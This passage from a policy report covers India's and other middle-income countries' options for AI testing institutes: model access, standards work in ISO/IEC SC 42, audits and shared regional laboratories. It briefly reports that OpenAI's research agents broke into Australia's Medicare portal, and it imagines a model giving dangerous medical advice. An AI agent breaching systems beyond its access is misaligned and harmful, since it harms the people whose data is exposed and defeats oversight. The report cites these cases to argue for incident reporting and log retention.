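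India could also offer companies a place to train models. Australia's parliamentary committee recommended that security agencies get early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia. The prime minister's department also advised attracting research and training to increase the country's leverage. India could attach a similar condition to land or power for data centres. This would work only with companies that want to train models in India, since a data centre that only serves Indian customers gives the government no special claim to an unreleased model.

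#### The American veto

Even a willing company may be unable to give India the access it wants. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees, and the company responded by disabling both models for everyone, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune*. More than 100 trusted American companies and institutions regained access within two weeks, according to Business Standard's *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026).

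Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Accounts conflict on whether Mythos 5 remained restricted. DW quotes Anthropic's announcement that the government had lifted controls on both models, but Gupta reported a few days later that American restrictions still limited Mythos 5 to the original members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for trusted partners. India was still seeking access then. DW also reports that the US had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

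India could not have prevented any of this by bargaining with Anthropic. Chaudhuri therefore proposes a "Trusted AI Corridor", a set of rules agreed between the Indian and American governments under which companies could legally share their most capable models. He expects American allies such as Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia to get access first. India is not a treaty ally, and its earlier requests for jet engines and drones took enormous effort. He writes that they eventually succeeded because of a push from the White House.

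India has alternatives, though they are weaker. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, said the ministry had begun testing critical software with models that were "60-70% as capable as Mythos". Gupta reports that Indian companies were increasingly considering Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and Qwen. Companies that switch are unlikely to switch back quickly, because they would have to repeat their performance tests and retrain staff. American developers therefore have a commercial reason to lobby for Indian access. But one expert Gupta quotes warns that the US government could see widespread use of Chinese models as a geopolitical signal, which might make it less willing to help.

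#### Has any middle-income country got pre-release access?

There is no public sign that any middle-income country has arranged with AI companies to test models that aren't openly available. The governments known to have testing arrangements with the companies are all rich, and so are the allies that Chaudhuri expects to get access first. Kenya belongs to the International Network, but where the network has published the names of the models used in its joint exercises, they were models that anyone could already download. A secret arrangement is possible, though a government with such access would have good reason to announce it.

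India is the middle-income country most likely to succeed, because of its market and its engineers. But it would probably do better to ask first for incident reports and an exemption for testers using public models. Both require little from the companies, which wouldn't have to send an unreleased model abroad. If India then handled sensitive findings well, it would have a stronger case for requesting more.

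India could also make its requests jointly with other governments. Krishnan said in July that India had exchanged notes on AI regulation with the EU and the members of Pax Silica, according to Prokerala. Companies can refuse one government more easily than several asking for the same reporting clause, and they would find a common clause simpler to follow.

### Dependence and capture

An institute that relies on companies for models, credits and its staff's next jobs may become reluctant to publish bad news about them. Political scientists call this capture, and it can also happen to independent testers. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports questions about the independence of outside evaluators as Anthropic and OpenAI expand their work with them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly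 designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people.

The risk arises in India because MeitY would oversee the institute while also promoting the AI industry and seeking access to Mythos. Suppose that, in the same week the ministry is asking Anthropic for a favour, the institute finds that Claude gives dangerous medical advice in Santali. An official could protect the request without suppressing the report, simply by asking for another month of checks.

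Agreeing on a right to publish before the test makes that kind of delay harder. Companies may object that a report could reveal trade secrets or help attackers. The institute can give them a set period to fix a problem and request the removal of specific details, as long as they can't veto the findings. Confidentiality terms should bind both sides, because evaluators also need to keep their reserved test questions private, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*.

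The government can afford to pay for the institute's access to commercial models, so the institute doesn't need free credits from AI companies for its main tests. Access for the 30-person institute would cost about ₹2.1 crore a year, which is 8 percent of its budget if it pays technical staff industry salaries and 15 percent if it pays them civil-service salaries. The institute could still accept credits for exploratory work if it publishes the amounts.

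Using several suppliers also reduces dependence. An institute that tests models from three companies can lose access to one and keep working. An open-weight model on the institute's own machines would have kept running through the June shutdown. But each extra company means another agreement to negotiate, which takes time from a small team.

Conflict-of-interest rules are harder to apply to a government. The AI Evaluator Forum letter says that an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company it tests, and that its pay should not depend on its findings. A government that buys ChatGPT for its ministries could fail the first condition. A workable compromise would be to keep the institute's staff out of purchasing and investment talks. Staff could also declare job offers from AI companies and stop working on those companies' models.

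### Terms to ask for

A middle-income country could put these terms in any agreement with an AI company:

- Notice of incidents within 72 hours of discovery, sent to a named office and covering internal research agents. OpenAI took 29 days to report the Medicare breach after recording it, and then wrote to a public inbox.
- A written description of the access for each test, including the model version, its safeguards and the number of days. The undefined "appropriate" access in the EU's code shows why this needs spelling out.
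- Permission to look for weaknesses in public models without losing the account, since companies can restrict testers as they do other users.
- The right to publish findings without the company's approval, as the evaluators' open letter demands, and a promise from the company not to keep the test questions or train on them.
- A statement that cooperation on testing earns no preference in public contracts. Australia's memorandum with Anthropic already contains one.
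- The right to leave a contract without penalty if a foreign government cuts off access, because Anthropic had to disable Fable 5 on the day of the American order.

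## Does it pay to take part in standards early?

A country gains from taking part early if it helps write the draft, and gains much less if it only votes. One vote among several dozen rarely changes the result, but an expert in the right working group can change the text that members vote on. Writing a separate national standard is riskier, as India learned with 5G. India has had more success abroad with free software that already worked at home.

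### How an AI standard is made

Many international AI standards come from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. SC 42 is the AI subcommittee of JTC 1, a joint technical committee on information technology run by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Each member country is represented by its national standards body, which for India is the Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS).

The committee has grown quickly. In December 2020 it had 31 participating members and six published standards, according to ISO. By September 2024 it had published 32 documents and was working on 44 more, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024). The plan gives the number of participating members as 40 in one place and 45 in another.

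Under the ISO/IEC *Directives* (2026), a participating member, or P-member, has to vote on every formal question and contribute to meetings. An observing member, or O-member, receives the documents and may comment and attend. A P-member that misses a required ballot gets a reminder, and becomes an observer if it doesn't give a satisfactory answer within four weeks. The same happens if it skips two committee meetings in a row and has no expert assigned to the work.

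Those duties take a lot of time. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Thirty Seventh Meeting of Artificial Intelligence Sectional Committee, LITD 30* (2024), an agenda from September, lists 21 votes that India had already sent to SC 42 and four more documents due that month. A country with two AI specialists in its standards body would struggle to read all the documents.

| Stage | What happens | Time allowed |
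|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | Members study an idea and may sketch an outline | 24 months |
| Proposal | P-members vote on whether to start the project | Usually 12 weeks |
| Preparatory | Experts in a working group write the working draft | No separate limit |
| Committee | P-members and O-members comment on the draft | 8 to 16 weeks per draft |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote, and may send comments | 12 weeks |
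| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final draft | 6 weeks |
| Publication | ISO and IEC publish the standard | |

ISO and IEC cancel a project that hasn't reached the approval stage after 36 months, though they can grant one extension of up to a year. A chair can skip the committee stage when the experts already agree. A draft that passes the enquiry vote and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication.

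### Why votes matter less than drafts

At the enquiry and approval stages, at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members must be in favour of a draft, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be against it. Abstentions don't count. Countries that are not P-members can also vote at these stages, but their votes count only towards the one-quarter limit.

Suppose 36 P-members vote, nobody abstains and no other country takes part. Two-thirds of 36 is 24, but a vote of 24 to 12 fails because a third of the votes are against and the limit is a quarter. The draft needs 27 votes in favour, which leaves nine against.

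| P-members for and against | Other countries | P-members in favour | All votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 to 12 | None vote | 66.7% | 33.3% | Fails |
| 27 to 9 | None vote | 75.0% | 25.0% | Passes |
| 27 to 9 | 4 against | 75.0% | 32.5% | Fails |
| 23 to 13 | 20 in favour | 63.9% | 23.2% | Fails |

Opponents also have to send technical comments with their votes, or the votes don't count. If four of the 12 opponents in the first row sent no comments, the result would be 24 to 8 and the draft would pass. So even a country that only wants to vote no needs someone who understands the draft well enough to criticise it.

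If 36 members vote on a draft, India would need nine allies to block it. Getting a useful sentence into the working draft would be much easier, such as one telling evaluators to report results separately for each language. Working groups decide by consensus, which means general agreement without sustained opposition from an important group, so a well-prepared expert can have a lot of influence. India would have to do this before the final draft, because ISO and IEC accept no technical changes at that stage.

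The Bureau of Indian Standards likewise tells its volunteers that experts registered in a working group develop the working draft, and national committees comment on later drafts. A country with no registered experts first sees the text when most of its structure is in place.

The proposer of a new standard has an even better position. It nominates the project leader and, under the rules, should supply a first draft or at least an outline. The committee may also appoint a project editor, who writes the successive versions. The editor must follow the group's instructions and set aside national interests, so an Indian editor could not simply write what India wants. But other experts have to argue against the existing wording to change it, and many will leave a reasonable sentence alone.

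A country also needs allies to start a project. In a committee of SC 42's size, two-thirds of the P-members voting must approve the proposal, and at least five of those that approve it must promise experts. If India proposed a standard for testing models in several languages, it would need at least four other P-members to promise experts. Brazil, Nigeria and South Africa are plausible partners, since SC 42's parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, listed all three with India among the P-members at its May 2026 meeting in São Paulo.

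### How a voluntary standard gains force

The simplest way to give a voluntary standard force is to make compliance a condition of winning a contract. An Indian state could, for example, require every bidder for its benefits helpline to be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI.

A law can also give standards legal force. Under the Bureau of Indian Standards Act of 2016, the central government can make an Indian standard compulsory for a product through a quality control order. The European Union uses a less strict method, presuming that a company that follows certain standards meets the matching legal requirements. India's planned AI law could use either method.

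International standards also matter in trade law. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires member governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. If a government follows the international standard for an aim such as safety, other members must presume that its rule is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though they can try to prove otherwise. A government that departs from the standard may have to justify its rule.

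If an international standard already describes how to test hospital scanners that use AI to find tumours, and India requires a different test, a country that exports the scanners could complain. India could reply that the international test is ineffective because it doesn't check performance on Indian patients. That is a respectable argument, but India would be much safer if the standard itself required testers to use local patient data. This is probably the best legal reason to have an expert take part when the working group writes the draft.

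The agreement covers goods, so it applies more clearly to the scanner than to a chatbot that an Indian company uses over the internet. Services come under a separate agreement with looser rules on technical standards. The goods agreement also excludes the specifications that governments write for their own purchases. India has not joined the WTO's procurement agreement, though some of its newer trade deals have chapters on procurement. India therefore has more freedom to require its own tests in public contracts than in rules that apply to everyone. Developing countries also have some leeway to depart from international standards that don't suit their needs.

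According to ISO/IEC, the WTO's committee on technical barriers to trade uses six principles to decide whether a standard is international. They include openness, consensus and attention to developing countries. These principles give India and Kenya grounds to ask for more participation, but both countries would still need experts who can take part.

### Laboratories and auditors

A buyer who asks for compliance with a standard needs a way to check it. This check is called conformity assessment, and it can involve testing, auditing or certifying a product or organisation. The supplier or the buyer can do this, or both can rely on an independent body. The independent body needs checking too, through a process called accreditation. In India, one national board accredits laboratories and another accredits certification bodies.

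India already tests and certifies digital equipment on a large scale. Its national identity system accepts fingerprint and iris scanners only if STQC, the technology ministry's testing and certification arm, has certified them. The written specification matters, but without laboratories to test the scanners, any manufacturer could claim to meet it.

Foreign recognition of test results also depends on accreditation. A Brazilian buyer has no particular reason to trust an Indian laboratory's test of a speech service for Hindi and Tamil. Accreditation bodies in many countries have agreed to recognise each other's work, so a certificate issued in one country can be accepted in another. India's laboratory accreditation board belongs to such an arrangement, which means a new AI testing laboratory could join the existing system once there is a suitable test method to accredit it against.

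The international rules for this are still new. When BIS wrote its September 2024 agenda, SC 42 was voting on whether to start work on a framework for conformity assessment schemes for AI systems. It had already published ISO/IEC 42001, the standard organisations are certified against, but members had agreed to allow more time for ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that audit them.

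Buyers also learn less from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate than they may expect. The auditor checks whether the company has sensible processes for managing AI, such as assessing risks and assigning responsibility. A speech-recognition company could pass even if its product misunderstood most callers from rural Bihar. A state government buying the service needs both the certificate and a test on recordings of its own callers.

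### What India has

#### The Bureau of Indian Standards

BIS has developed over 100 standards for AI, big data and robotics, according to Tech Observer, but that number overstates how many India wrote itself. Its AI committee, LITD 30, had to review five AI and big data standards in 2024–25, and all five were identical to ISO/IEC documents. Copying a good standard is usually sensible because it saves years of work and makes exports easier. The committee has also started work on a national standard on levels of specification for AI systems, in parallel with discussions at SC 42.

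Kavita Bhatia of MeitY, the IndiaAI Mission's former chief operating officer, chairs LITD 30. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *LITD 30-Artificial Intelligence Sectional Committee* lists 43 members, including Infosys, Intel's Indian subsidiary, several institutes of technology and the agricultural research council. It classes none of them as a consumer group, a regulator or a laboratory, although STQC is listed under ministries. TEC and CERT-In, the two other government bodies that have published AI standards or audit guidelines, don't have their own seats. If they and the Bureau write conflicting requirements, companies will have good reason to complain that the bodies' roles overlap.

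#### India's share of the work in SC 42

In September 2024, Indians held none of the 11 posts for convenors, who lead SC 42's working groups. The UK and Japan had two each, and Canada, the United States, Ireland, China, Italy, France and South Africa had one each. Americans also held the posts of chair and committee manager.

India did better at securing editor roles. SC 42 had approved four Indian proposals, all with Indian project editors. Two had become published standards, one on managing big data analytics and the other on guidance for AI applications. The other two, on verifying AI systems and benchmarking their quality, were still in progress. The one on verification reached the committee stage that autumn, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards.

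That gave India at least four of SC 42's 76 published and active projects, or 5 percent. An equal split among 40 P-members would give each fewer than two, so India had about twice an equal share, but none of its four is as commercially important as ISO/IEC 42001. Three more Indian ideas, on reliability, generative AI and removing personal details from training data, were at an earlier stage.

It is less clear how far these editors represent India. Two of the four worked for ABB and Intel, foreign companies with large Indian offices. They presumably know their subjects well, but their employers also have commercial interests. Nisheeth Srivastava of IIT Kanpur edited the benchmarking project, which is relevant to Mayank Vatsa's complaint in Business Standard that India lacks home-grown benchmarks.

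India's delegation for SC 42's October 2024 meeting in France had 14 people, six of whom planned to travel. Six of the 14 planned to attend the group on testing AI systems. Only one, attending remotely, was listed for the group on natural language processing, which was writing a standard on evaluation methods. That is a strange balance for a country with 22 scheduled languages. A South African helped to lead the language group.

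Experts who register to work on standards don't always contribute. When the Bureau of Indian Standards asked its registered experts in 2024 what they were contributing, it marked several of them "No further response". Most experts have full-time jobs elsewhere, and commenting on drafts rarely helps an academic's career.

India knows how to manage international committees from its work in other fields. BIS leads 15 technical committees at ISO and IEC, according to *India Leads 15 Global Standards Panels as BIS Expands International Role*. But India seems to lack AI specialists with time to spare.

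#### TEC's fairness standard

In July 2023 the telecommunications department's TEC published a voluntary standard for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems. An assessor estimates the risk of bias, chooses fairness measures and sets acceptable limits for them, then tests the system against those limits.

A bank could use this for a model that approves loans. It would compare approval or error rates between groups, such as men and women, and investigate if the gap exceeded the limit. The method suits such decisions better than a chatbot's open-ended answers, where people first have to agree on what counts as a worse answer. It also needs data on the groups being compared, and many Indian lenders don't record caste.

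TEC's early standard gave India something specific to test and improve. But companies have little reason to pay for a rating that no buyer or regulator asks for. A single large public contract that required one would probably do more to get the standard used than another revision would.

#### CERT-In's audit guidelines

CERT-In, the national team that responds to cyber-attacks, has more auditors to work with. On 4 November 2026 it issued guidelines for auditing the security of companies' AI systems. They call for classifying systems by risk, monitoring them continuously, reporting incidents within six hours and keeping logs for 180 days, according to Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026). The two time limits match those in CERT-In's general cybersecurity directions of 2022, so many companies already have procedures for them.

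The log requirement could be especially useful. OpenAI found the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal almost two months after it happened, by reviewing old logs of its agents' work. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would no longer have had the ones it needed.

CERT-In had approved 231 organisations to carry out cybersecurity audits by January 2026, according to the Press Information Bureau. Under its 2025 general audit guidelines, these organisations audit government departments and private companies, including those that choose an audit voluntarily, according to Mondaq. CERT-In can therefore turn a new guideline into audits much faster than a body that has to train auditors first.

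These auditors know how to break into a network and check access controls. Few are likely to know whether a language model gives safe medical advice in Santali, or whether its benchmark score is meaningful. The planned institute could train some of them and write the tests they use. Otherwise, AI audits may end up checking only ordinary security.

### Do early movers win?

#### Posts in SC 42

The history of SC 42 gives some support to the idea that taking part early helps. When JTC 1 set up the committee in 2017, the American standards body took on the secretariat, which it still holds, according to ISO. The first chair, Wael Diab, is due to stay until the end of 2027. China hosted the inaugural meeting in 2018 and later came to lead a working group. A country normally keeps a secretariat until it gives it up or fails to do the work, and working group convenors can serve any number of three-year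 terms.

Joining a particular project early matters more than having joined SC 42 in its first year, and latecomers can still gain a role when the committee takes up a new subject. SC 42 and ISO's language committee confirmed their joint group on natural language processing only in April 2024, and South Africa got one of the two convenor posts. The rules limit a chair to nine years in total, so SC 42 will need a new chair soon. Its business plan also lists training new editors as a challenge, because the committee has so many projects.

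#### 5Gi

India's attempt to get ahead in mobile networks is a more serious test. Indian engineers worried that 5G would suit dense cities better than villages, where towers are far apart. They persuaded the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, to include large rural cells among the situations 5G had to handle. India's telecommunications standards society then produced 5Gi, a version of 5G that helped signals from phones reach distant towers.

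The ITU approved 5Gi in November 2020 and included it in its official 5G recommendation in February 2021. The recommendation also included the technology of 3GPP, the partnership of standards bodies whose specifications nearly all the world's mobile networks use. India had its own internationally approved 5G standard before any Indian operator had launched a 5G service.

The approval did not create a market for 5Gi. Indian operators and their suppliers objected that 5Gi would require changes to equipment made for the global market, which would raise costs and could cause problems with international roaming. Global manufacturers had little reason to maintain a separate version for India, and few Indian companies could build complete networks without them.

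In December 2021 the two sides agreed to merge 5Gi into the 3GPP standard, and 3GPP included 5Gi's features in the release it finished in 2022. The separate standard had lasted less than two years. Indian operators launched 5G in October 2022 with mainstream equipment.

India failed if it wanted an Indian standard that others would have to follow, but it partly succeeded if it wanted better rural coverage, because Indian ideas entered the specifications that the whole industry uses. The ITU's approval may even have given India some leverage in the talks. But India's standards society was already a partner in 3GPP, so it could have pressed for the same features there without asking operators to consider a second standard. The episode supports taking part in technical work early, but not developing a separate national standard.

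#### Digital public infrastructure

India's payment and identity systems spread in nearly the opposite way. The payment system, UPI, began in 2016 and handled about 20 billion payments a month by August 2025. Singapore linked its own system to UPI in 2023, and Namibia and Peru agreed in 2024 to build systems based on it. A group at an institute in Bengaluru used lessons from Aadhaar, the identity system, to develop MOSIP, free software for national identity systems, which the Philippines and Ethiopia have adopted.

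These countries could look at a system that hundreds of millions of people were using, try the software and talk to the engineers. They didn't have to give up existing equipment. It also mattered that MOSIP is free and had support from foreign foundations. The comparison with 5Gi is therefore uneven, since a government can install new identity software by itself, but a mobile network has to work with phones from everywhere.

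An AI test is more like MOSIP than a mobile network. Kenya's health ministry could use an Indian test for farm or medical advice without replacing anything, translate it into Kiswahili, and drop it if it proved useless. India would learn which parts work in other countries and could then propose the method to SC 42 with evidence and an ally. *Inspect India Evals* could be a starting point once someone has run it with enough questions.

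Wide use doesn't give a test the legal standing of an international standard, though. If India's method were only popular software, a foreign government could still object to an Indian rule based on it by pointing to a different ISO standard. So India would also need to work on the standards committees.

### The danger of fixing standards too soon

A standard can also come too early. Suppose India had used the first trial of *Inspect India Evals* to certify any model that refused all five harmful requests. All five models in the trial would have passed, although the test was too small to rule out frequent failures. Companies would then have trained their models on similar requests, and officials would have had to defend the certificate or admit that it meant little.

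Even definitions go out of date quickly. SC 42 published its standard on AI terms and concepts, ISO/IEC 22989, in July 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. By 2024 it was preparing an amendment to cover generative AI. The older definitions did little harm, but a compulsory test that also left out generative AI could have let unsafe products through.

Europe's experience shows that AI standards can miss their deadlines. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards supporting the EU's AI Act by the end of April 2025. The first draft, on quality management, did not reach public enquiry until October 2025. The EU has since postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028. Companies that had prepared for the original date had spent money without knowing exactly what auditors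 would check.

The delay fits the view that measurement science was not ready. It is hard to write a test for "appropriate" accuracy when researchers disagree on how to measure accuracy in a general-purpose model. But immature science only partly explains the delay, because the standards bodies also had to reach consensus among hundreds of experts and turn legal ideas about fundamental rights into technical requirements. Rushing this work might have done more harm than the delay.

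The European delay is partly an opportunity for India. SC 42 has a group for cooperation with CEN and CENELEC, and longstanding agreements allow European bodies to adopt international standards. Text that an Indian editor writes in SC 42 could therefore become part of a European standard. India can't count on this, because the European bodies can also decide that an international standard doesn't fit European law and write their own.

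Some subjects are ready for standards now. Evaluators can agree on terms, what an audit log should contain, and reporting every score with its margin of error and the number of questions. Those rules will stay useful when models change. Tests of agents and pass marks for dangerous abilities are much less ready. Even the International Network's best-practice guide leaves out tests of agents.

ISO and IEC committees that can't settle every technical question in time can publish a technical specification while work on a full standard continues. India's project on verifying AI systems is a technical specification. A buyer can try the method in a contract, and the committee can correct it before it becomes harder to change.

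### What it costs

The estimates below assume that technical staff are paid the industry salary used earlier, ₹0.8 crore a year, and that each trip to an SC 42 meeting costs ₹300,000. They exclude BIS's own staff and any laboratory work.

| Choice | Assumption | Cost in ₹ crore |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt an international standard unchanged | Ten experts spend three days each on it | 0.10 |
| Edit an international standard | An editor spends a third of their time and two experts a tenth of theirs for three years, with six trips | 1.46 |
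| Write a national standard | An editor spends a third of their time and five experts a tenth of theirs for two years | 1.33 |

Writing a national standard costs India about as much as editing an international one. Writing its own saves on travel and can be faster, but India has to supply all the experts. Adopting an existing international standard is far cheaper than either, so it is the sensible choice wherever the text is good enough.

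The larger costs of a national standard come after it is written. If 100 companies each have to spend ₹1 million on an Indian test in addition to the international one, together they will spend ₹10 crore, over seven times the cost of writing the standard. They will pass some of that on to Indian buyers, and a few small suppliers may stay out of the market. Those costs may be worth paying for a test that catches dangerous medical advice in Indian languages, but they would be hard to justify for a slightly different set of definitions.

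Much of the cost of sending experts doesn't appear in any government budget, because employers pay their salaries. This saves the government money, but it gives companies an advantage over universities and consumer groups. Infosys can treat an engineer's time on a standard as a business expense, while a university gets very little in return for a professor's time.

The government could correct some of that cheaply. Sending six people to two SC 42 meetings a year would cost about ₹0.36 crore ($42,000), less than half the assumed salary of one engineer. Securing the experts' time would be harder. Indian experts on the verification project were meeting every week in 2024 to prepare their contributions, and an academic is unlikely to keep that up for three years unless somebody pays for part of their time.

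## When is a shared regional institute better than a national one?

A shared institute suits small countries that use the same AI models but can't each hire a technical team. It can write software, design tests and rent computing power for all its members. Members still need small national teams who know the local languages and advise local regulators. Proposals for shared bodies exist in Africa, Asia and Latin America, but none of these bodies seems to be testing AI models for its member governments yet.

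### The African proposals

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) proposes one AI safety institute for the whole continent. It would test models developed in Africa, study AI risks there and seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models too. Universities and civil society groups would help, and local task teams would work on particular problems such as political disinformation. The institute would advise national regulators without taking over their powers.

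The proposal doesn't name a host or a budget. It calls for funding from companies and non-profit organisations, so the institute could end up depending on firms whose models it tests.

*Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) proposes starting with a temporary group of experts. The Africa AI Council, a body initiated by Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries, would convene the group and then create a permanent task force to check whether AI models in use meet safety standards. As countries built their own units, the task force would become a forum for exchanging methods. A government could therefore get help early and still build a national institute later.

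Wiaterek and colleagues argue that a regional task force could act faster than national plans, which often take 12 to 24 months. Nineteen months later, there is no public sign of the task force. It may also fit awkwardly under the Council, which Wiaterek and colleagues expect to focus on innovation and avoid heavy regulation.

The closest Africa has come to a shared regional institute is the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which the University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance launched in late 2025. Canadian and British aid pays for it, according to AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025). The Canadian funder, IDRC, calls it the twelfth AI laboratory in its African university network and the first to focus on policy and governance.

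The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security mainly does research and training. Its *About the Hub* page lists 15 honours students, four master's students and one doctoral student. The hub also plans workshops on attacking models to find their weaknesses, and courses for African policymakers. People from the university, the Global Center and IDRC had helped write *Toward an African Agenda*, so the hub follows naturally from that paper. But African governments did not choose it as their shared institute and do not fund it.

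Some African countries are building their own AI bodies. Rwanda approved a national AI agency in June 2026 (Whitehead, 2026, *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency*). Eswatini has launched an AI standards centre that aims to reduce dependence on outside assessments (Omelo, *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*). These bodies could later join a shared system, or they could compete with it for the same donors and specialists.

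### Hubs and councils elsewhere

Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, propose regional hubs in cities such as Nairobi, São Paulo and Jakarta. Local organisations would use the hubs to build expertise, coordinate projects and prepare for international negotiations. The hubs would serve more as meeting places than as laboratories. Okolo and Raji suggest funding AI research and development with "AI development bonds", but a public testing body would struggle to repay a bond because it earns very little.

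In February 2024 ASEAN, South-East Asia's regional bloc, published a voluntary guide that sorts AI systems into three levels of risk and matches each with a degree of human control. It includes risk assessment templates, which a company in Laos could use without waiting for a national law. In 2025 ASEAN's leaders also backed plans for a regional AI safety network. For now, Singapore's free testing software is probably more useful to its neighbours than a new regional institute would be.

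In Latin America, a 2023 ministerial meeting in Santiago produced a working group led by Chile and a proposal for an intergovernmental council on AI. Ministers met again in Montevideo a year later, but Okolo and Raji don't report any technical staff or test results. Researchers have made more progress than ministers, with Chile's national AI centre leading work by institutions across the region on Latam-GPT, an open language model. This collaboration shows that countries can share language data and computing without a treaty.

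The Commonwealth has had an AI consortium since April 2023. Rwanda leads it, and its other members include Bangladesh, Sri Lanka, Mauritius and Fiji. The consortium offers courses and support for start-ups, but Okolo and Raji do not describe a programme for testing models.

### What Kenya has built at home

Kenya has done much more AI diplomacy than AI testing. Its special envoy on technology, Philip Thigo, represents the country in the International Network. The government does not appear to have named a host body for a national institute or published a staff list or budget. The clearest technical output from Kenya's membership is the Kiswahili part of the Network's multilingual exercise.

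Kenya still started ahead of its neighbours. Segun and colleagues cite an index of 41 African countries that found work on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11. Only Kenya had evidence from government policy, government action and outside organisations. The index used data from before December 2023, so it is a poor guide to which country leads in 2026.

Kenya's national AI strategy for 2025 to 2030 requires 152 billion shillings, or about $1.2 billion, according to The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub*. That is close to the IndiaAI Mission's whole allocation, though Kenya's economy is far smaller. The figure is an estimate of what the strategy needs, not a budget allocation. Germany, the EU, Canada and the UK helped develop the strategy.

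Foreign governments and multinational companies also provide most of Kenya's AI research money, according to the International Science Council's *Kenya AI* (2026). Microsoft, Google and IBM have research laboratories in Nairobi. The city therefore has people who could test AI models, but some of those best placed to do it work for companies that sell such models.

A Kenyan bill published in June 2026 would create an independent AI commissioner and new duties for high-risk systems, according to EY's *Kenya publishes Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026). The commissioner would need someone to check companies' evidence, so there would be clear demand for a small national testing team.

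That September, Kenya was working on an AI safety declaration with countries including Australia and the UK, and wanted to lead African efforts to protect children from AI risks, according to Capital FM Kenya's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026). Whitehead's *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Kenya also signed a declaration with Anthropic on responsible AI, research and applications. Declarations can bring training and useful contacts. But if a company tells Kenya that its chatbot is safe for children in Kiswahili, Kenya still needs people who can check whether that is true.

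### What countries can share, and what it saves

According to Aggarwal and colleagues, a 2024 World Bank report recommends shared testing infrastructure and support for governments that can't maintain full risk teams. Sharing saves money on testing software, which costs about the same to write for one country as for five. But each country has to pay for its own expert review of answers in local languages, because a Ghanaian doctor who judges answers in Twi is no help with answers in Amharic.

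Suppose five countries each want an AI safety office. Each office has six engineers at $60,000 a year and six local experts and advisers at $40,000. It spends $200,000 on computing and access to models, $100,000 on language data and $100,000 on premises and administration. The total is $1 million per country.

Alternatively, the five countries could run one laboratory with twice as many engineers and twice as much computing power as a single office. Each country would keep its six local experts and its language budget, and would still pay half its administrative costs. The laboratory would spend another $100,000 on administration, and coordination would cost $30,000 per country.

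| Yearly cost in thousands of dollars | Five separate offices | Shared laboratory and five national teams |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 1,800 | 720 |
| Computing and access to models | 1,000 | 400 |
| Local experts and advisers | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Language data | 500 | 500 |
| Premises and administration | 500 | 350 |
| Coordination | 0 | 150 |
| **Total** | **5,000** | **3,320** |

With a shared institute, each country pays $664,000 a year instead of $1 million, about a third less, and gets access to a team of 12 engineers, which can attempt harder tests than a national team of six. But the five countries employ only 12 engineers in total instead of 30. The smaller staff is efficient if the separate offices would have built the same tools five times. If the countries needed all 30 engineers, the yearly saving would fall from $1.68 million to at most $0.6 million.

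The number of members matters too. The technical side of a separate office costs $610,000, and the shared laboratory costs $1.22 million plus $30,000 per member. With *n* members, sharing is cheaper when:

1,220 + 30*n* < 610*n*

This is true for three or more countries. Two would do slightly better alone, unless they could manage with a smaller laboratory.

Sharing an institute does not usually reduce local costs, but language data is a partial exception. Kiswahili is an official language in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, so the three could write one set of Kiswahili questions and save up to $200,000 of the $300,000 they would spend separately. They would still need different questions about their clinics and identity documents. Countries with a common language may therefore save more by pooling than neighbours without one.

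Segun and colleagues plan benchmarks in more than 25 African languages. Eighty questions per language are enough to find large gaps between models, so 25 languages would need 2,000 questions. One laboratory could maintain the software for all 25 languages, but it would need at least 50 reviewers if two people checked the answers in each language.

Computing is the easiest part of an institute to share. In February 2026, Italy's Cineca supercomputing centre and a partner offered 1.5 million GPU-hours to 130 African innovators, according to UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026). That is enough to run about 170 GPUs for a year, more than five times what the 30-person Indian institute in the earlier estimate would use. The offer went mainly to companies and start-ups. A similar gift could supply a shared laboratory's computing, but the laboratory would still need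 reviewers.

### What goes wrong

#### Choosing a host

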